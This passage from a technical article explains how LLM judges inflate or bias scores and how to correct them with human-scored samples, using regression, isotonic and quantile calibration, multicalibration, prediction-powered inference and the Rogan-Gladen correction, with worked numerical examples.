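They repeated the scoring with GPT-5. It ranked the systems almost identically, with only two neighbours swapping places, but its scores averaged about 4.2 across the nine systems while Gemini's averaged 6.9. No human rated the quality of these reports, so either judge could be more accurate, but they can't both match human scores. Asking for strictness evidently doesn't fix the level of the scores, because each model applies a different standard when told to be strict. The instruction can also make a judge too harsh. In Zhou's coding test, a judge with a strict prompt rejected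 90% of the correct programs.

### Revising the prompt until the scores fit

Human scores can guide the wording of a judge's prompt. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, generated 120 reports with Alibaba's Qwen research agent and had three experts score them all. They then revised the prompts for their judge, GPT-4o, by hand until its scores came close to the experts' averages. The final prompt tells the judge to give satisfactory work about 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and to rarely score above 3 or below 1.

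With this prompt, the judge's quality scores still differed from the experts' by an average of 0.72 points, or 18% of the scale. For redundancy, which the judge assessed by comparing pairs of paragraphs, the average difference was only 0.31. Fan and colleagues don't give the error before the revisions, or say whether the remaining errors were mostly overestimates or underestimates. When the judge later scored four commercial systems on 100 other queries, 18 of the 20 average quality scores were above 3. The reports may have deserved those scores, but no experts rated them.

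Even the 0.72 is probably too low, because Fan and colleagues measured it on the same 120 reports they had used to revise the prompt. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts that all have a true average error of 0.72, and chance moves each measured error up or down by about 0.05. The lowest measured error among the ten will typically be about 0.64. The developer will report 0.64, but the error on new reports will still average 0.72. The usual protection is to set some of the human-scored reports aside, revise the prompt on the rest, and test the final prompt once on the reports set aside.

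Fan and colleagues also ran a ranking test with three new reports for each of the 120 queries, and the judge matched the experts' ranking 61.11% of the time. That percentage equals 220 out of 360, so it probably counts reports that the judge and the experts put in the same position. Random guessing would match a third of them on average. The test reused the queries from the original 120 reports.

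### Finer rubrics and quoted evidence

A more detailed rubric doesn't always bring a judge's scores closer to people's, even though it leaves less to the judge's interpretation. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected two expert ratings for each of 45 research reports and had five LLM judges score the same reports. When the judges gave only an overall impression, their scores had an average correlation of 0.64 with the experts'. Adding broad dimensions such as structure and analytical soundness raised the correlation to 0.67, but breaking these into 101 detailed items lowered it to 0.62. With only 45 reports, differences this small could be due to chance, but the extra detail didn't bring a large gain.

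Guidance for each task did help, raising the correlation between judges and experts to 0.75, not far below the 0.81 between the experts themselves. An expert in the subject listed what an adequate report had to contain, as statements that a judge could check against the text, and a second expert reviewed the list. This guidance supplies some of the knowledge that a reference would, without holding up one finished report as the model. It also made the five judges more consistent with one another, but an expert has to write new guidance for every task. Han and colleagues report correlations, which don't show whether the guidance lowered inflated scores.

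In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a method called RULERS. A model first turns the human rubric into a checklist of 20 items, which stays fixed for every text in the task. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and supports its marks with quotations. A program checks that the quoted words occur in the text. Finally, a formula fitted to 200 human-scored texts converts the results into a score on the human scale.

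The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Unlike correlation, kappa falls when a judge scores everything too high.

| Texts | One overall score | Overall score with a fitted formula | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
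| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Short texts written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The middle column is a control. It shows that a formula alone improves an ordinary judge's scores, but most of the gain for both kinds of essay came from something else. The quotations seem to have contributed little, since removing them lowered agreement by only 0.02 to 0.05, about the size of the statistical error. The checklist is a more likely source because it gives the formula several scores, while the ordinary judge gives only one. Hong and colleagues didn't test this by giving the formula several scores from an ordinary judge. The quotations are still useful because a person who doubts a score can look up the evidence for it.

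### Converting scores with a formula

The other approach is to accept the judge's scores and learn how they relate to human ones. People score a sample of the texts (often called the anchor set), and the developer fits a formula that turns the judge's score *J* into an estimate of the human score *H*.

Suppose the judge's scores on the sample have a mean of 4.2 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.4. The human scores have a mean of 3.3 and a spread of 0.9, and the correlation between the two is 0.6. Linear regression finds the straight line with the smallest squared errors:

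slope = correlation × human spread / judge's spread = 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.4 = 1.35

intercept = 3.3 − 1.35 × 4.2 = −2.37

*H* = 1.35 × *J* − 2.37

A text with a 4.6 from the judge therefore gets 3.84. Another method gives the converted scores the same mean and spread as the human ones, and ignores the correlation:

new score = 3.3 + (0.9 / 0.4) × (*J* − 4.2)

This turns the 4.6 into 4.2. The table compares both methods with a third, which only subtracts the average gap. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference from the human scores. The values in the last column are calculated assuming that all the scores follow a bell curve.

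| Method | A 4.6 becomes | Mean | Spread | Typical error | Texts at 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.40 | 1.16 | 69% |
| Subtract 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 4% |
| Regression | 3.84 | 3.3 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 10% |
| Match mean and spread | 4.2 | 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 22% |
| Human scores | – | 3.3 | 0.90 | – | 22% |

Regression gives the best estimate for a single text, so it suits a developer who wants to know how good a particular report is. With a correlation of 0.6, a text that scores one standard deviation above the judge's average is, on average, only 0.6 standard deviations above the human average. The estimates therefore cluster around the human average, and even a 5 from the judge becomes 4.38. A developer who counted the estimates at 4 or above would conclude that 10% of the reports were that good, while human raters would give 22% of them a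 4 or above.

Matching the spread gets that share right but makes larger errors on single texts, because it stretches the judge's mistakes along with the real differences. It also makes the scores of different judges comparable. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends matching for this purpose and advises running every new judge on the same anchor set. But matching hides whether a judge is useless. If the judge's scores had no correlation with human ratings, regression would give every text a 3.3, which would expose the problem. Matching would still spread the texts over the whole scale, so the scores would look like human ones without indicating which texts were good.

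A straight line fits poorly when the judge inflates weak texts more than strong ones and the inflation doesn't shrink at a steady rate as scores rise. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher judge score should never give a lower estimate of the human score. Suppose that texts to which a judge gives 6, 7, 8 and 9 have average human scores of 3.0, 5.5, 5.1 and 7.4. The averages for 7 and 8 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them. If there are equally many of each, both become 5.3, while 6 becomes 3.0 and 9 becomes 7.4. This corrects each part of the scale separately, but texts the judge scored 7 and 8 now have the same score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that the average estimate exactly equals the human average on the sample used to fit the method.

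The method can also raise scores that are too low. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three LLM judges that were stricter than a panel of medical experts. The researchers used 330 expert evaluations to fit a separate isotonic formula for each judge and each criterion. The formulas made the judges agree more closely with one another, but also narrowed the range of scores, because every score went up and none could exceed 5.

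Quantile mapping matches the judge's scores to the whole distribution of human ratings, not only to its mean and spread. If the judge scores a text higher than 80% of the others, that text is given the score that is higher than 80% of the human ratings. RULERS ends with a step of this kind. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) takes a similar approach because it treats a judge's scores as ordered ratings rather than measurements with equal steps.

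*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges for measuring how AI performs in occupations, found that a formula can correct the average score without fully correcting the share of high scores. Without correction, the judges' average was off by 1.22 points in the median case, and the share of texts scoring 7 or more was off by 24 percentage points. Subtracting a constant, fitting a straight line and isotonic regression all reduced the error in the average to almost nothing. But the share was still off by about 11 percentage points in the median case, and by 35 to 40 in the worst. Getting the share right required a formula that directly predicted whether people would give a text 7 or more.

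In the same audit, a method that ignored the judge and used only the human scores from the rest of the sample also got both the average and the share right. A correct average after calibration is therefore no evidence that the judge is any good. That evidence has to come from individual texts that were not used to fit the formula.

### When one formula doesn't fit every text

None of these formulas can separate texts that the judge gave the same score, as judge B did in the table near the start. A formula that always rises with the judge's score also can't reorder texts that the judge ranked wrongly. Fixing either problem requires more information about the text, such as separate scores for several criteria or the probability-weighted scores described earlier.

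A single formula also fails when the judge's bias differs between groups of texts. In the earlier example of authorship bias, the judge scored machine-written reports 1.2 points too high and human-written ones 0.3 points too high. If there are equally many of each, the scores average 0.75 points too high. Subtracting 0.75 from every score leaves the machine-written reports 0.45 points too high and the human-written ones 0.45 points too low. The overall average is then correct, but the authorship bias is still 0.9 points.

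In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges scored essays by English learners lower than trained raters did. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the same level as the raters only 29.8% of the time, but adding one level to each of its scores would have raised agreement to 59.6%. The researchers chose this shift after trying several on the same essays, so the second figure is somewhat too high.

The same shift had opposite effects on two collections of chatbot replies, although the judge had rated both for how engaging the replies were, using a three-level scale and an identically worded criterion. Adding a level raised Gemini's accuracy from 23.3% to 80.0% on the first collection but lowered it from 63.4% to 40.8% on the second. The human raters seem to have used the scale differently, since they gave the top level in 59.4% of their ratings for the first collection and 34.7% for the second.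 A correction fitted on the first collection would therefore have made the scores on the second much less accurate.

When developers know what the bias depends on, they can include that factor in the formula that matches the judge's scores to human ratings. *Causal Judge Evaluation* adds response length and reports that this improved the ranking. To correct authorship bias in the same way, a developer would need human ratings of both human-written and machine-written texts, and would have to know whether a person or a machine wrote each new text.

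### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a more general method for correcting predictions for many groups at once. It requires predictions to be right on average within each group at each predicted value, not only overall.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) applies the idea to comparative judging. The judge sees two answers and states how confident it is that people would prefer the first. Suppose people agree with the judge 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Ordinary calibration would leave these scores unchanged. But people might agree 70% of the time when the judge's favourite is the longer answer and 90% when it is the shorter one. A multicalibrated judge would lower its confidence to 70% in the first case and raise it to 90% in the second.

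If *Y* is 1 when people prefer the first answer and 0 when they prefer the second, and *f* is the judge's confidence in the first answer, then the bias for a group of comparisons is:

bias = largest absolute value, over all bands of confidence, of the average of (*Y* − *f*)

The bands matter because a judge could be overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%, and the two errors would cancel in a single average. The correction can also change verdicts. If it lowers a judge's confidence in a longer answer from 55% to 45%, the other answer wins.

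The system, called CaLLM, doesn't need the groups to be defined in advance. It computes an embedding of each answer and takes the difference between the two embeddings. An algorithm then searches these differences, together with the judge's confidence, for kinds of comparison where the judge is consistently wrong in one direction, and adjusts the confidence there. It learns to do this from comparisons that people have already decided.

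The researchers tested CaLLM on five collections of human preferences, with an open model from Meta as the judge. The table shows the median reduction in each kind of bias. The right-hand column gives the best result among four methods designed for particular biases.

| Bias towards | CaLLM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| An answer's position (first or second) | 64% | 36% |
| Longer or shorter answers | 60% | 22% |
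| Answers by the judge's own model family | 46% | 31% |

CaLLM raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. It also reduced bias more than ordinary calibration with human labels in all 14 combinations of collection and bias. Adding information about which answer was longer reduced the remaining length bias by 32% on average, so specifying a known bias helps.

The gains depended on having many labels. The remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest collection, which had 73,900 comparisons, and 13.4% on the smallest, which had 709, although small samples also make the measurement noisier. Few developers have thousands of human judgments about long reports.

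For score inflation, CaLLM's main limitation is that it handles only comparisons. The researchers leave pointwise scoring to future work. Applying the same principle to pointwise scores would require the average of (*H* − *J*) to be close to zero for machine-written and human-written texts separately, at every level of the judge's score. Checking this would take many human ratings. Two kinds of author, three length ranges and four score ranges make 24 groups, so 200 ratings would leave about eight for each.

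### How many labels, and what about new systems?

A flexible correction can learn more complicated biases than a linear one, but it needs more human ratings. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution of scores. With 100 labelled texts, the linear correction matched the distribution of the target scores better, and the two were equally accurate on individual texts. With 1,500, the neural network did better on every measure. The paper advises starting with the linear correction and paying for more labels only if it leaves a clear pattern of errors. The target scores seem to have come from UltraFeedback, a public collection rated by GPT-4, so the results may differ for human raters, who are less consistent.

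Hong and colleagues varied the number of labels from 50 to 200. For the argumentative essays, 50 labels were nearly as good as 200, with agreement of 0.69 compared with 0.71. For the summaries, agreement was only 0.28 with 50 labels and 0.40 with 200. An ordinary judge with a fitted formula did better with 50 labels, at 0.36. When labels are scarce, a method with many inputs can do worse than a simple one because it fits chance patterns in the sample.

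Developers can also train a model to predict human ratings from other evidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites one such system, LLM-Rubric, which learns how a judge's answers relate to each person's ratings, so it can allow for generous and harsh raters. Developers can also use the linear probes described earlier, but if a probe was trained only on good and bad labels, they still need a formula to convert its output to the human rating scale.

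All of these corrections assume that new texts resemble the labelled ones. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tested this with a learned model that assembles a panel of LLM judges. The researchers left one collection of summaries out of the training data, then measured how well the panel ranked those summaries for faithfulness to the source. On a set of dialogue summaries, the panel's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.70, better than the 0.64 of a fixed panel. On SummEval, it did worse than the fixed panel, with 0.63 compared to 0.68.

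A formula that converts a judge's scores to human ratings may not work for a new writing system if its reports are much better than those in the labelled sample or contain different kinds of mistakes. Developers can test for this before they rely on the formula. If they have human scores for reports by five systems, they can fit the formula on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each system has been left out once. Large errors on the left-out systems would mean that each new system needs human ratings of its own.

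## How can an average score be corrected with a small human sample?

Many benchmarks report only an average score for each system, which is easier to correct than individual scores. A judge may score one report two points too high and the next correctly. A developer can correct the average without knowing which reports were misjudged, because the correction requires only the judge's average error, which can be estimated from a small sample of human scores.

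### Adding the average error back

For any text, the human score equals the judge's score plus the difference between them: *H* = *J* + (*H* − *J*). The same is true of averages. The judge can score every text cheaply, which gives the average of *J*. People then score a random sample of the texts, which gives an estimate of the average difference:

estimate = mean of *J* over all texts + mean of (*H* − *J*) over the sample

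Suppose an LLM judge gives 2,000 reports an average score of 4.2. People score a random sample of 100 of these reports and give them an average of 3.5. The judge's average for the same 100 is 4.1, which is 0.6 higher than the human average, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 reports is 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6. This is slightly higher than 3.5 because, going by the judge's scores, the reports in the sample were slightly weaker than the full set.

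Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) discusses it as a way to evaluate systems that write long texts, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites a growing number of uses in AI evaluation. Without it, as *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) explains, evaluators seem to have to choose between a few human scores, whose average is unbiased but imprecise, and many automatic scores, whose average is precise but possibly biased.

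The estimate has two sources of uncertainty, one for each average. If the judge's scores have a spread of 0.5 and the differences *H* − *J* have a spread of 0.8, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5² / 2,000 + 0.8² / 100) = 0.16

The 100 human scores alone, with a spread of 1.0, would give a margin of 0.20. Nearly all of the 0.16 margin comes from the second term, so having the judge score more reports would hardly reduce it.

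If you subtract 0.6 from all 2,000 scores and then treat them as if people had given them, the margin is only 0.02, which is too small because it ignores the uncertainty about the 0.6. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against doing this.

The gain in precision depends on how consistent the judge's error is across reports. Judge A, in the table near the start, scored every report exactly one point too high, so a single human score would correct its average. Judge B gave every report a 4, so the estimate is the human average for the sample. Judge C ranked the reports in reverse, which makes *H* − *J* vary twice as much as the human scores do, so using its scores makes the estimate less precise than ignoring them.

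A refinement called PPI++ protects against bad judges by giving the judge's scores a weight, *λ*:

estimate = human mean on the sample + *λ* × (judge's mean over all texts − judge's mean on the sample)

This is the original formula when *λ* = 1 (3.5 + 0.1 = 3.6), and it uses only the human scores when *λ* = 0. The method estimates the best weight from the data. In large samples, the result is never less precise than the human scores alone. In very small samples it can be less precise, because the weight is poorly estimated.

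### How many texts do people need to score?

Arawjo gives a formula for how many human scores a corrected estimate is worth. If people score *n* of *N* texts, and *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs, then:

effective number of human scores = *n* / (1 − *ρ*² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

The table applies this to 100 human scores and 2,000 texts.

| Correlation | *ρ*² | 100 human scores are worth |
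|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 109 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 124 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 161 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 215 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 434 |

Arawjo concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using if *ρ*² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. The judges that Han and colleagues tested on research reports would just reach 0.4 when they gave an overall impression (correlation 0.64, *ρ*² about 0.41) and would easily exceed it with expert guidance for each task (correlation 0.75, *ρ*² about 0.56). The judge in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* would add almost nothing, since its average correlation was 0.30 (*ρ*² about 0.09).

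Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works in the other direction, from the precision a study needs to the number of human scores. If *m* human scores would be enough without a judge, the number needed with one is:

*n* = *m* × (1 − *ρ*²) / (1 − *ρ*² × *m*/*N*)

In Kim's example, a study needs an average as precise as 200 human scores would give, and *ρ*² is 0.7. With 2,000 judge scores, 65 human scores are enough. With 400 judge scores, the formula gives about 92. The number of human scores can't fall below 200 × 0.3 = 60, however many texts the judge scores.

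To find *m* without a judge, a developer can choose a margin of error and calculate (1.96 × spread / margin)². If human scores have a spread of 1.0 and the margin is 0.1, people would have to score 384 reports. With a judge whose *ρ*² is 0.4 and 2,000 reports, they would have to score about 250. That is a useful reduction, but 250 long reports are still a lot to read. The developer also needs to estimate *ρ*² before the study, usually from a pilot, and if that estimate is too high, the study will be too small.

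People can also score a larger share of the texts on which the judge is less reliable. Kim considers two groups of 500 texts, with a *ρ*² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 human scores, people need to score at least 94 texts, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. The gain is modest, since scoring an equal share of each group would take about 101 by the same formula.

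Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores for each system being compared, and the paper's accompanying software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15.

### Correcting a pass rate

When a judge gives only a pass or a fail, developers can use another correction. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If *p* is the true pass rate and *q* is the rate that the judge reports, the pass-rate equation given earlier becomes:

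*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from research on medical screening tests:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The lenient judges of programming feedback described earlier had a sensitivity of about 0.96 and a specificity of about 0.25. If 60% of outputs are actually good, a judge with exactly those rates will mark 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 87.6% of all outputs as good. Applying the formula to that score gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.60, the true share.

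Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in *q* by almost five. If chance raises the judge's pass rate by 2 percentage points, the corrected rate rises by 9.5. Errors in the specificity also affect the corrected rate. If the estimate from the labelled sample is 0.30 instead of 0.25, the formula gives 68%, and if it is 0.20, the formula gives 48%.

The table compares five ways to estimate the pass rate when the judge has graded 2,000 outputs and people have checked 100 of them, 60 good and 40 bad. The margins are approximate.

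| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 87.6% | ±1.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 60% | ±30 points |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 60% | ±9.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 60% | ±9.1 points |
| The 100 human verdicts alone | 60% | ±9.6 points |

The judge's own pass rate has the smallest margin of error but is wrong by 27.6 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction is right on average, but it is so imprecise that the developer would get a much better estimate from the 100 human verdicts alone.

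The Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than the same number of human verdicts only when the judge is quite accurate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out how accurate in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited outputs. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.85 for both, and at 0.85 the correction helps only when about half of the outputs are good. At 0.90, it helps when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots was accurate enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

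Lee and colleagues also estimate that about 200 human labels can produce a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. Their example is unusually favourable because the judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, passes 30% of outputs, which by the formula means that none of the outputs is good. If half were good, an interval of that width would require about 640 human labels with the same judge and about 384 without it.

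An important advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that it can remain valid when the true pass rate changes. Suppose the developer has human labels only for an old system, 60% of whose outputs were good, and wants to evaluate a new one whose true rate is 90%. The judge passes 93.9% of the new outputs. Subtracting the judge's 27.6-point error on the old system would give only 66.3%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives 90%, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems.

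### One correction for two systems

Often they aren't the same. Suppose a judge overrates reports by system X more than reports by system Y:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Judge's average | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| After subtracting the average error of 0.4 from both | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| After subtracting each system's own error | 3.4 | 3.6 |

People think Y is better, but the judge scores X higher. Subtracting the same number from both averages can't change their order, so X still ranks first, and its score now appears to have been checked against human ratings. Y ranks first only if each average gets its own correction.

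A shared Rogan-Gladen correction makes this worse, because it divides the gap between the systems by the same small number as before:

*p*₁ − *p*₂ = (*q*₁ − *q*₂) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. The shared correction widened this gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3), so a reader would have confidently concluded that the better model was much worse.

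In Fiedler's figures, the judge's sensitivity and specificity for Qwen's answers added up to 1.38, so the divisor was 0.38, and 12.7 / 0.38 is about 33. For Gemma's answers, the divisor would have been only 0.09, which means the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

Correcting each model's score separately helped but didn't fully solve the problem. With Rogan-Gladen corrections, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. Doubling the labels lowered the estimate only to 14.2 points, and the interval still excluded the true gap. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, no correction deserves much trust.

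Before using the same correction for different systems, a developer can compare their divisors. If the divisors clearly differ, the systems shouldn't share a correction, but a shared correction can still be wrong when no clear difference shows up. On mathematics questions, the two divisors were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could be due to chance. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model.

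The same problem can arise with groups of texts. Arawjo used 860 essays by English learners on four topics. Trained raters gave the essays on each topic nearly the same average score (3.06 to 3.15 out of 5), and the differences weren't statistically significant. The combined scores of six LLM judges agreed well with the raters' scores (weighted kappa 0.66), but the judges overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 and underrated those on another by 0.06. A standard test on the judges' scores therefore found a highly significant difference between topics that the human scores didn't show.

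Arawjo then corrected the judges' scores with 30 human-scored essays per topic, and the difference was no longer significant. Over 300 repetitions with different samples, the corrected analysis produced a false difference 3.7% of the time, the same rate as an analysis using only the human-scored essays. The judges' scores helped modestly, making 30 human scores per topic as useful as about 47.

### Choosing the sample

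These corrections also depend on how the developer chooses the texts that people score. If people score only the shorter reports to save time, and the judge inflates long reports more than short ones, the correction will be too small. The sample should be random within each system. People can score a larger share of some kinds of text, as in Kim's design, but the calculation must then weight each score to offset its text's higher or lower chance of selection. Using earlier results to choose which texts to label next requires special methods, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* develops for comparisons between models.

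A developer shouldn't use the same human scores to improve the judge's prompt and to correct its average, just as a revised prompt needs testing on fresh texts. The same model with the same prompt has to judge the whole set. If the judge changes, the new one has to score the sample, but people don't need to score it again.

### Reporting how good the judge is

The most direct measure of inflation is the signed error, the average of *J* − *H*, with its margin. For pass/fail verdicts, this is the judge's pass rate minus the human one. Papers more often report agreement, either as a raw percentage or as Cohen's kappa, which is calculated as follows:

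kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The table shows all three measures for the lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25.

| True pass rate | Judge's pass rate | Signed error | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 94.4% | +1.9 points | 91% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 87.6% | +27.6 points | 68% | 0.24 |

The weakness is visible in the kappa but not in the 91% agreement. But the kappa is the same in both rows, so it can't measure how much the judge inflates the pass rate.

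The largest comparison of these measures, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), tested 21 judges on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the difference to chance agreement, which it puts at about a third because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). Chance agreement at that level can explain only part of the difference, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The agreement figures leave out the cases that people called a tie. If the kappas include them, as seems likely, much of the gap comes from judges picking a winner in those cases.

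Their other results show why a single test isn't enough. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where verdicts concern correctness rather than preference. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself, yet it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers swapped places. Length had almost no effect on any judge's verdicts, unlike in the summary comparisons described earlier, but the researchers used only one prompt.

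Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, testing both orders, repeating the evaluation at least three times and using at least two benchmarks. They also warn that companies sometimes update models without notice, so the date of the test matters as well as the model's name. But all their tests were comparative, so a judge could do well on every one and still give inflated scores.

Average scores still need correcting when the judge agrees closely with humans. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, uncorrected scores produced the most false differences between systems when weighted kappa was between 0.8 and 0.9, a level of agreement researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because such a judge makes few random errors, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

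*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge will seem less reliable on texts of similar quality than on texts that vary widely, and recommends reporting the spread of the human scores. No reliability figure can show how often the judge passes bad work or fails good work, so a developer who wants to know this needs human labels.

Agreement between people is a realistic standard for an LLM judge, so the judge's agreement with an expert should be compared with the agreement between two experts. Agreement between LLM judges can't replace this comparison. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three LLM judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but the pattern in the judges' scores didn't match the human scores. The judges and annotators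 all ranked the three set-ups under test in the same order, so they disagreed only about the scores.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts can't be distinguished from the agreement between experts. They haven't yet collected the expert grades needed to try this. With only a few grades, even a poor judge might pass, because the uncertainty would be too wide to distinguish it from an expert. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable shortfall in agreement in advance and require enough human scores to rule out a larger one.
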